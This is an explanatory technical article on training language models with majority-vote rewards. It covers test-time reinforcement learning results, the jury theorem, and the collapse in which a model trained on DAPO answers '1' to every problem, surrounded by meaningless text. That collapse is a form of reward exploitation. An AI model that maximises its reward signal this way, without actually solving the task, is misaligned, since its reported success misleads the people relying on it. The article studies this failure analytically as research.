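# When majority-vote rewards reinforce a language model's wrong answers

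## How a model is trained on its own majority vote

Majority-vote reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions that come without answers. The model writes many solutions to the same question, a program finds the most common final answer, and the training makes that answer more likely. Researchers use the method mostly on mathematics problems, because a program can easily check whether two final answers agree. Its present form dates from the spring of 2025.

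A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how probable each next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model produces solutions, a scoring rule gives each solution a reward, and an update to the weights makes the solutions with high rewards more probable. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, called gold training here, a solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the gold label (the true reference answer) and 0 if it does not. Gold labels take human work to produce, and they do not exist for questions that no person can solve. Majority voting replaces the gold label with the answer the model itself gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, training rewards the mistake.

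### One training step

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use nearly the same training loop. Each step begins with a small batch of problems, 16 in most of the runs by Shafayat and colleagues. For each problem, the model writes a group of rollouts, which are complete answers with their reasoning. The rollouts in a group differ because the sampling is partly random. Shafayat and colleagues draw 32 per problem. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 for the vote and keep 32 of them for the update, which saves computation.

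A program then extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts how often each answer appears. The majority answer is the most frequent one, whether or not more than half of the rollouts give it. It is called a pseudo-label when it is used in place of the true answer. Shafayat and colleagues exclude rollouts with no readable answer from the vote, and they drop the problem if no rollout has one. The majority-vote reward is 1 for every rollout that gives the majority answer and 0 for every other rollout. It requires no extra computing, since gold training also needs a group of rollouts for each problem.

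Before the update, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

The update adjusts the weights using the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, multiplied by that rollout's advantage. This makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues mainly use, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model and takes a new majority vote.

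Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, and eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 7, 9 and 20. The majority answer is 12, with three of the eight votes.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage from the vote | Gold reward | Advantage in gold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 15 (true) | 2 | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 7, 9, 20 | 1 each | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |

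Training on the majority vote makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely and penalizes each of the two correct rollouts as much as each of the three other wrong ones. Training on the gold answer with the same eight rollouts would make 15 more likely and every other answer less likely.

Subtracting the mean also makes every advantage zero when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters out such groups for this reason. Under majority voting, a group that unanimously gives the same wrong answer contributes nothing either, so training on that problem doesn't correct the error. A gold label wouldn't help, because every reward would be 0. The two methods differ when the rollouts are all wrong but disagree with each other. The problem still contributes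 nothing to the update under gold labels, while majority voting rewards the most common wrong answer and makes it more probable.

Two measures describe how good the pseudo-labels are, and computing either one requires the gold labels. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is the true answer. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the pseudo-label as they would from the gold label. In the example, the pseudo-label is wrong, but the rollouts ending in 7, 9 and 20 correctly receive 0, so reward accuracy is three eighths. Reward accuracy is 100% when the pseudo-label is right. When the pseudo-label is wrong, reward accuracy is 100% minus the shares of rollouts that gave the majority answer and the correct answer. If the answers are widely scattered, most rewards can therefore be correct even when the majority answer is wrong, which Zuo and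 colleagues call a "lucky hit". At the start of one of their runs, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, label accuracy was 37% and reward accuracy was 92%.

These two figures are consistent. The 8% of rewards that were wrong must all fall on the 63% of problems with a wrong pseudo-label, where they affect about 13% of the rollouts. But however high the reward accuracy is, every positive advantage on a problem with a wrong pseudo-label goes to a wrong answer. The correctly rewarded rollouts on such a problem are other wrong answers, which the update makes less likely.

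The experiments repeatedly use four problem sets. MATH-500 is a test set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. AIME is the harder invitational exam that follows the AMC, with 30 problems a year and whole-number answers. DAPO-17k is a training set of about 17,000 competition problems, many of which *DAPO* reworded so that each answer is an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the reworded problem is a + b + c.

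### When a vote finds the right answer

The classical result on voting and truth is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group choosing between two options, one of them correct, where each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group (using only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

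Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p = 60%. Three votes are all right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five votes, this rises to 68.3%. The two extra votes change the result only if the majority led by one vote and both extra votes go against it. When p is above one half, they are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. When p is below one half, the opposite is true, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With p = 40%, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three votes and 31.7% with five. For 51 voters who are each right 60% of the time, List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, compute that the majority is right 92.6% of the time. By symmetry, the figure is 7.4% for voters who are each right 40% of the time.

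For a language model, p is the probability that a rollout is correct on one particular problem, not the model's average accuracy over a problem set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the difference matters. Voters who share evidence tend to be wrong together, so their votes aren't independent. Holding the shared causes fixed and looking at one kind of case at a time can restore independence, but some of those cases will be misleading ones, where the typical voter is more often wrong than right. Rollouts seem to be an extreme instance. They come from the same weights and the same question, and once those are fixed each rollout is an independent draw, so the theorem applies almost perfectly to each problem. On problems that mislead the model, adding more rollouts therefore makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

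Most mathematics problems, however, have many possible wrong answers, so the vote can still favor the correct one when accuracy is below one half. List and Goodin extended the theorem to any number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if a model gives the correct answer in 30% of samples and each of seven wrong answers in 10%, 64 rollouts will contain on average about 19 votes for the correct answer and about six for each wrong one, so the correct answer usually wins. If a single wrong answer instead appears in 35% of samples, the correct answer usually loses, and adding rollouts makes that more likely.

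A correct answer with a narrow lead also needs a large group to win reliably. In one of List and Goodin's cases, each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the correct option, a 20% chance of choosing each of three wrong ones and a 10% chance of choosing a fourth. The correct option wins outright 36% of the time with 11 voters, 65% with 51 and 98% with 301. With 32 or 64 rollouts, a correct answer with this lead would still often fail to win.

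Pass@1 is the accuracy of one sampled answer, maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer among k samples, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. On the problem with seven rivals at 10% each, pass@1 is 30%, pass@8 is 94%, and maj@k rises towards 100% as k grows. On the problem with one rival at 35%, pass@1 and pass@8 are the same, but maj@k falls towards zero. A model can therefore produce a correct answer in many of its samples that the majority vote almost never selects when k is large.

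### Voting and self-training before 2025

Researchers first used voting to choose a language model's answers, without training the model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each question and returned the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It also helped much weaker models, such as the 20-billion-parameter UL2, which rose from 4.1% to 7.3% on the same problems. That gain fits the many-option theorem better than Condorcet's original. But on a letter puzzle that UL2 never solved, accuracy stayed at 0.0%, because a vote cannot select an answer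 that no sample contains.

Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) turned the votes into training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions per question from a 540-billion-parameter model, kept every solution that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them, without using any gold labels. Majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They acknowledged that the majority answer "is not necessarily a correct answer", but found that wrong majority answers usually had fewer solutions supporting them and so added fewer examples to the training data.

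The reinforcement-learning loop lacks that protection. Under imitation, a winning answer with 80% of the samples contributes four times as many examples as one with 20%. In reinforcement learning, the winning samples' total advantage is their number multiplied by one minus their share, which is 0.16 times the group size in both cases.

Researchers had already seen this problem in image classifiers. In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, for which its own predictions serve as pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe how a network that fits its own wrong labels grows more confident in the errors and resists later change, which they call "confirmation bias". On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with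 4,000 true labels gave an error of 11.4%, and blending pairs of training images and their labels cut this to 7.2%. With only 500 true labels, the error was 32.1% even with blending. Arazo and colleagues then put a minimum number of truly labelled images into every batch, but label-free training on majority votes has no true labels to include.

The 2025 loop also differs from the 2022 fine-tuning in when it takes the vote. Huang and colleagues voted once and trained on a fixed list of solutions, whereas the loop takes a new vote each time it returns to a problem, using rollouts from a model that earlier votes have already changed. Some of that change is sharpening, the movement of probability onto answers the model already favours. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, sharpening converges on a single answer. The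 outcome then depends a good deal on the base model, which here means the model before label-free training begins, including any earlier training.

Repeated updates could correct a wrong majority answer or entrench it. Training on other problems might improve the model's reasoning until the correct answer, second at the first count, wins the vote. Or the wrong answer could become more common with every update until the correct one hardly ever appears among the rollouts, which is called lock-in. In collapse, which concerns a whole run, true accuracy falls while the majority-vote reward keeps rising. Predicting which of these will happen requires experiments, because Condorcet's theorem assumes voters whose accuracy stays fixed, and here training on each vote changes the model.

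## Training on the test questions: the first gains and the gaps in them

Zuo and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in April 2025. They took a benchmark's questions without the answers, trained a model on its own votes over those questions, and then scored it on the same questions, which is why the method is called test-time reinforcement learning. The scores therefore measure performance on problems the model has already trained on many times, though without the correct answers.

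### The runs and their gains

Zuo and colleagues ran GRPO separately on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. They made more passes through smaller sets, with 10 through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME's 30 problems. At 64 rollouts per question, AIME alone took more than 150,000 rollouts. Most models could write up to 3,072 tokens per rollout. To measure pass@1, they sampled 16 answers to each question.

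The table shows pass@1 in per cent before and after training. The Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama comes from Meta. Qwen's Math versions had extra training on mathematical text.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
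| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and it seems to be repeatable. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, it solved 5 of the 30 problems before training and 13 after. Zuo and colleagues report three more runs alongside their code, which solved 13, 13 and 14 problems. Models that had already been through long reinforcement learning improved too. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B went from 66.7% to 75.0% on the same problems, and Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason at length, went from 72.5% to 82.5%.

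More surprisingly, the trained models beat their own initial majority votes. A model that learned to reproduce its initial majority answers perfectly would raise its pass@1 only to its initial maj@k. Zuo and colleagues call this the limit of older self-training, in which the model imitates a fixed set of winning solutions. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended with a pass@1 more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy of 64 single answers after training exceeded the accuracy of a 64-answer vote before training on every benchmark they compared. Maj@k also rose, so some votes that were initially wrong must have become right.

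Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, since a model that has improved produces better votes, which give better rewards. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the model improves on a problem where the first vote was wrong. Transfer from other problems is the obvious candidate, and in their tests a model trained on one benchmark also did better on the others. Wilson and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a more exact explanation, in which errors on different problems cancel out within a batch.

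They also compared majority voting with gold training on the same test questions, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and the two accuracy curves nearly coincided. The two methods give identical rewards whenever the majority answer is right, which it usually is on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites one measurement in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME questions. The close match on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that the two methods would perform similarly on AIME.

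### How much of the gain was mathematics

Some of the improvement probably reflects a baseline score that was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, point to several evaluations that put the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues report a baseline of 46.7%. Measured from 64%, the rise to 83.4% would be 19 points instead of 37. Chandak and colleagues attribute such gaps to prompts, sampling settings and programs that fail to read an answer, and argue that reinforcement learning may mostly teach a model to handle the test format.

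The response lengths that Zuo and colleagues report fit that suspicion. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. It also wrote its longest solutions to the easiest problems, averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it averaged 624 tokens on those problems and solved 71.2% of them. A model that does worse on easy problems than on medium ones is likely failing at something other than the mathematics, such as stopping once it has an answer. Majority-vote rewards can teach a model to stop, since a rollout with no readable answer can't match the majority answer.

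Another reason for caution is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500 under almost any reward. Chandak and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, another 2025 paper, in which the model gained 28.8 points with gold labels, 26.5 with majority voting and 21.4 with random rewards, so majority voting gained about five points more than random rewards. The model may also have already seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore regard every result with this model on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 as open to doubt.

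*Reasoning or Memorization?*, which studies this contamination, notes that gains from weak or wrong rewards seldom carry over from Qwen2.5 to models like Llama. Here, however, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15.1 points on MATH-500, 9.0 on AMC and 5.4 on AIME 2024. These gains are smaller than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, but memorized questions can't easily explain them.

### Where the gains were missing

On AIME 2024, two weak models improved little or not at all with training. Mistral-Nemo, a general-purpose model, fell from 0.8% to 0, and DeepSeek-Math-7B rose only from 1.9% to 2.5%. With 16 answers to each of 30 problems, Mistral-Nemo lost about four correct answers out of 480, and DeepSeek-Math-7B gained about three. These changes are too small to mean much by themselves, but the right answer will rarely win a vote if the model hardly ever produces it.

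A model's average accuracy over samples can also rise when its most probable solution doesn't improve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's sampled accuracy on AIME rose from 7.7% to 15.8%, but with greedy decoding it solved 6 of the 30 problems both before and after training.

GPQA-Diamond scores changed little for any model in the table, from −1.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tripled its AIME score, to +4.9. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and most of these models began only a few points above that. When a model is close to guessing, its majority answer carries little information, however many rollouts go into the vote.

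Zuo and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of prior knowledge. To test this, they split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately.

| MATH-500 level | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 26.2 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 16.8 |

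The gain shrinks steadily as the problems get harder, as their explanation predicts. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the experiment varies difficulty without measuring prior knowledge separately. Accuracy before training would have been a poor predictor of the gain, since Levels 1 and 5 began within four points of each other. Even the hardest level improved, and none of these averages shows wrong votes outweighing correct ones.

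A more direct test came a year later. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by majority vote on 1,024 problems and found lasting improvement only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the one with specialized mathematical training. To change a model's prior knowledge, they then trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by examples of full written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved it. The same text followed by examples of bare solutions didn't help. Prior knowledge therefore seems to matter, but extra mathematical text alone was not enough.

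Poor training settings caused other failures. In two unsuccessful runs on AIME 2024, with a badly chosen sampling temperature or batch size, entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's choices are) stayed high. Zuo and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 made the model explore more and use its prior knowledge better, and that small, difficult datasets needed more training passes. These failures look different from lock-in, where the model settles on a wrong answer, because a model with persistently high entropy hasn't settled on any answer. Zuo and colleagues do list collapse among the risks that their method shares with other reinforcement learning.

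### Accurate rewards from inaccurate labels

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on AIME 2024 even though 63% of its first pseudo-labels there were wrong. Zuo and colleagues point to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the wrong label. Before training, the model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers on average, so most wrong answers were scored correctly this way, and reward accuracy was 92%. Over the run, label accuracy rarely passed 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

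They also suggest that a weaker model may receive more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and scatters them more widely. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which describes a method that puts the rewards into the model's prompt instead of updating its weights, repeats the reasoning and reports 16.56% label accuracy and 71.71% reward accuracy on AIME 2024.

Reward accuracy can be high even when the majority vote rewards only a wrong answer. Suppose that of 64 rollouts, 13 share a wrong answer, 3 are correct, and the other 48 are wrong in many different ways. The 48 scattered rollouts get 0, as they would from the gold label, so reward accuracy is 48/64, or 75%. But the 13 win the vote and get 1, while the 3 correct rollouts get 0, so every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. If all 64 rollouts enter the update, the mean reward is 13/64, or about 0.20. Each of the 13 then gets an advantage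 of +0.80, and the 3 correct rollouts get −0.20, the same as the 48 scattered ones. With the gold label, the correct rollouts would have got +0.95 and all the others −0.05.

He et al. describe a reward of 0 for a correct minority answer as appropriate, but the gold reward would be 1, so the 0 is an error under their own formula.

Reward accuracy is high in the example mainly because most rollouts are wrong and 0 is the right reward for a wrong rollout. A rule that gave 0 to all 64 rollouts would be right 61 times, for a reward accuracy of 95%, but the model would learn nothing because every advantage would be zero. On AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 12.9% of its sampled answers right, the same rule would have had a reward accuracy of roughly 87%, which makes 92% less impressive. The same arithmetic explains the claim about weak models. Under 1% of Mistral-Nemo's answers were correct,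 so the rule would have had a reward accuracy of more than 99%.

For wrong answers to scatter, there must also be many possible ones. If the majority answer to a four-option question is wrong, it must be at least as common as each of the other two wrong answers, so reward accuracy can't exceed two thirds. This may partly explain why GPQA scores hardly changed.

A better guide to the direction of learning compares how often correct and incorrect rollouts earn the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training with faulty rewards and find that everything turns on the sign of one quantity:

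J = share of correct rollouts rewarded − share of incorrect rollouts rewarded

In their model, accuracy rises when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and falls when J is negative. They saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. For the 64 rollouts above, J is 0/3 − 13/61, or about −0.21, despite the 75% reward accuracy. Under majority voting, J is 1 on any problem where the vote is right and negative where it is wrong, provided some of the rollouts are correct, so a good average over problems can include both kinds.

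Zuo and colleagues' averages do support a more favourable reading of the run as a whole. At the start, 8% of rewards were wrong, either because a wrong majority answer got 1 or because a correct minority answer got 0. When the majority answer is wrong, the correct answer can't be more common than it, so unrewarded correct rollouts made up at most 4% of the total, and wrong majority answers made up between 4% and 8%. If the 16.6% share of majority answers describes the same rollouts, the remaining 8.6% to 12.6% were correct and rewarded. At least three quarters of all correct rollouts were therefore rewarded, against fewer than a tenth of the wrong ones. J was strongly positive over all 30 problems, which is a better reason to expect learning than the fact that 92% of rewards were right.

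Zuo and colleagues also cite reinforcement learning's general tolerance for inaccurate rewards, but that tolerance depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Unlike a majority vote, flipped rewards don't single out the answer the model already prefers. In experiments that used the model's own wrong answers as labels, the average loss over five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with a tenth of the labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. Rahman and colleagues, who replaced gold labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, found that Qwen models in mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of labels replaced, while Llama models did noticeably worse from 50%. Some models can tolerate wrong labels of this kind, but in these experiments the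 remaining labels were correct and stayed fixed through training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, found that rewards in later training on majority votes were about 94% accurate, and that most of the errors were rewards for wrong answers.

Accurate zeros may not be needed to explain the AIME result. A label accuracy of 37% means that the first vote was right on 11 of the 30 problems, and on those problems training on the majority vote is the same as training on the gold answer. A model that always answered those 11 correctly and solved nothing else would score 36.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended at 40.2%. Sharpening on problems with a right vote could therefore account for most of the rise. The average doesn't show what happened on the other 19 problems, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in such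 runs more problems go from right to wrong than the model truly learns.

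## Training on 17,000 problems: early parity, then collapse

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, never more than 500 at a time. In May 2025, Shafayat and colleagues tried the more usual arrangement of training a model on a large set of problems and testing it on different ones. They called their version Self-Rewarded Training. With about 17,000 training problems, it kept pace with training on the correct answers for several hundred steps. Then accuracy fell sharply, and by the end the model gave the same answer to almost every problem.

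### Three training sets

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 12,000 problems from MATH, on the AIME problems of 1983 to 2023, and on DAPO-17k with its duplicates removed. For comparison, they ran gold training on each set. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC during training, averaging over 32 answers per question.

Their algorithm, RLOO, compares the reward of each of a problem's 32 rollouts with the mean of the other 31 instead of the mean of the whole group. This makes every advantage 32/31 times as large and changes nothing else. They also subtracted from the reward a penalty for diverging from the base model, measured by how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to the same text. Such penalties are commonly used to keep a model from drifting into strange outputs.

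Majority voting at first matched training on gold labels on all three sets. On MATH, the gains were about the same. On the old AIME problems, majority voting did as well as gold labels or better over ten passes. The AIME had fewer than 1,000 problems in those years, so ten passes at 16 problems a step come to only about 600 steps. Since training on DAPO collapsed after a similar early match, that is too short a run to say much about collapse.

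On DAPO, accuracy peaked between 400 and 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that gold training finally reached. It then fell on all three test sets, while gold training kept improving. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without post-training on reasoning tasks, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH. Its results on the old AIME problems were mixed. So the collapse is not unique to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although both models belong to the Qwen family.

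### What happened at the turning point

At 16 problems a step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,100 steps, so the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass, when the model had trained on each problem at most once. Repeated training on the same problems, reinforcing the same wrong answers each time, therefore can't explain the collapse. The change must have spread from problems the model had trained on to ones it had not yet seen.

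Around the turning point, the majority-vote reward jumped, and both entropy and divergence from the base model rose steeply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by meaningless text. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is 8. Before training, the model began a sensible solution, noting that the square root of 2023 is about 44.98 and that the number being squared must be divisible by 5. After 1,200 steps, it produced the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

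The model could produce meaningless text without losing reward because the majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer. A rollout with one stray word and a 1 gets the same reward as a rollout with a page of reasoning and a 1. Only the divergence penalty discouraged such text, and it was evidently too weak. The example also shows that entropy is an unreliable guide to whether a model has settled on an answer, since the tokens became more random while the final answers became identical.

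### Why one answer to everything earns the full reward

The average majority-vote reward on a problem is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. If 20 of 32 rollouts give that answer, the average reward is about 0.63. It reaches its maximum of 1 when all 32 give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose a model's first majority answer is right on 40% of the training problems. The table compares three ways it could get the full reward.

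| What the trained model does | Majority-vote reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem in every rollout | 1 | 100% |
| Always repeats its first majority answer to each problem | 1 | 40% |
| Answers 1 to every problem | 1 | Close to 0% |

Shafayat and colleagues describe the constant answer as the optimal policy under this reward. More exactly, it is one of many optimal policies, since any model that always agrees with itself earns the same reward. Once the divergence penalty is included, the constant answer should even be worse than the second row, because it takes the model much further from where it started. So maximizing the vote reward can't by itself explain why training ended at a constant answer.

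A better explanation is that the constant answer is much easier to learn. The model can't solve every problem, and settling on a separate answer for each one takes many separate changes. On DAPO, the next batch always contained new problems on which it hadn't settled. Learning to always answer 1 is a single change that earns full reward on every problem, including unseen ones. Shafayat and colleagues give essentially this explanation, suggesting that a steady supply of new problems pushes the model towards an overly simple strategy, but they did not test it directly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) later developed a mathematical theory along these lines, in which a parameter that shifts all answers the same way receives the reward signal from every problem at once.

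Gold labels remove the incentive to answer 1 to every problem, because that answer then earns a reward only when it is correct. But switching to gold labels after the collapse would be too late, because when all the rollouts in a group end in 1, they get the same reward and provide no training signal.

The same end state has occurred outside mathematics. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions using majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output.

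### One shared answer or many separate ones

Giving the same answer to every problem is different from lock-in, where a wrong answer takes over on one problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a given problem converges to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is right. The paper offers this proof as an explanation of why majority-vote training collapses.

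Convergence on the model's initial favourite answer to each problem doesn't seem to be enough to explain the collapse on DAPO. If that were all that happened, the model would end up repeating its first majority answers, as in the second row of the table, and its pass@1 would settle near its initial maj@k, which is usually higher than its initial pass@1. A model that answers 1 to everything must have abandoned many of its initial favourites, including correct ones.

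Shafayat and colleagues also saw something close to the single-problem outcome. When they trained and tested on the same 30 AIME 2024 questions, as Zuo and colleagues had done, the majority-vote reward approached its maximum and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. For nearly every question, the model's outputs had converged on a single answer. These answers must have differed from question to question, because accuracy stayed high, but some were presumably wrong and locked in.

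They conjecture that the size of the training set made the difference. With 30 questions, the model's sampled answers to each one soon agree, the advantages shrink to zero, and learning stops before a shared answer can spread. This explanation fits both runs, but AIME 2024 and DAPO differ in more than size. He et al. later varied the number of problems in controlled tests.

Training on AIME 2024 and training on DAPO both end with a majority-vote reward close to 1, so the reward alone can't distinguish the two outcomes. Counting the model's different majority answers across a batch of unrelated problems would distinguish them without gold labels. The count would stay high on AIME 2024 and fall to one on DAPO.

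### Easier problems put off the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues suspected that difficult training problems make collapse happen sooner. They argued that when a model can't solve a problem, it loses less by abandoning what it learned in pretraining and giving the same answer every time.

On an easy problem where 90% of the rollouts already agree, switching to a constant answer can raise the average reward by at most 0.1. On a hard problem where the most common answer has only 20% of the rollouts, the switch can raise it by 0.8. The model therefore has much more reward to gain from switching when the training set is full of hard problems.

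Their first evidence is a comparison of MATH and DAPO. On MATH, the easier set, collapse came only after more than two passes. At 12,000 problems and 16 per step, that is more than 1,500 steps, compared with a peak at 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, so collapse came much later in steps as well as in passes. But the two sets differ in answer format as well as difficulty. DAPO's answers are all integers, so 1 is at least the right kind of answer to every problem. Many MATH problems call for a fraction or an algebraic expression, which may make it harder for the model to settle on one answer for every problem.

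A second experiment used only DAPO problems. Shafayat and colleagues had the base model write 32 solutions to each problem. They ranked the problems by how often the model was right, which requires gold labels, and separately by the share of solutions that gave the majority answer, which doesn't, and kept the easiest third under each ranking. Training on either subset showed no collapse over three passes. Those passes took about 1,100 steps, as many as one pass through the full set, so they went well past the point where performance had started to fall in the full-set run. Qwen3-14B-Base didn't collapse on the same subsets either, even though they were selected using the smaller model's solutions.

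Training on the easy third also gave accuracy comparable to gold-label training on all of DAPO. Majority voting on the full set had peaked at about 75% of that level, so including the harder two thirds made the result worse. Hard problems that the model never solves are harmless under gold labels, but majority voting still rewards wrong answers to them.

During the easy runs, the majority-vote reward rose quickly and then stayed around 0.9. Shafayat and colleagues think this kept the model from learning to exploit the reward, because almost all the rollouts agreed and little signal was left. The winning rollouts' total advantage is 0.25 times the group size when half the rollouts agree and 0.09 times when nine tenths do. The updates were therefore perhaps a third as strong as on an evenly divided problem. They expect the model could still collapse with longer training.

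The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, however. The easy subset had a third as many problems, and the model trained on each one three times instead of once. If a constant answer spreads because training keeps introducing new problems, a smaller set would delay collapse even if its problems were no easier. Training on a random third of DAPO would have separated the two explanations. The result does show that training length alone didn't cause the collapse at 400 to 600 steps.

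### Labels fixed in advance

The constant answer earns full reward only because the pseudo-labels change along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by fixing the labels before training. They sampled rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems, stored the majority answer to each problem, and used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the stored answers throughout the run.

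Under this rule, a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. Training was much more stable than with repeated voting, and performance was comparable.

This is the paper's most informative experiment about the cause of the collapse. The stored labels came from the untrained model and must have contained many errors on a set this difficult, yet training on them didn't lower accuracy in the same way. Wrong labels alone therefore don't seem sufficient to cause the collapse, at least over runs of this length. The collapse seems to require feedback, in which each update changes the model that casts the next votes.

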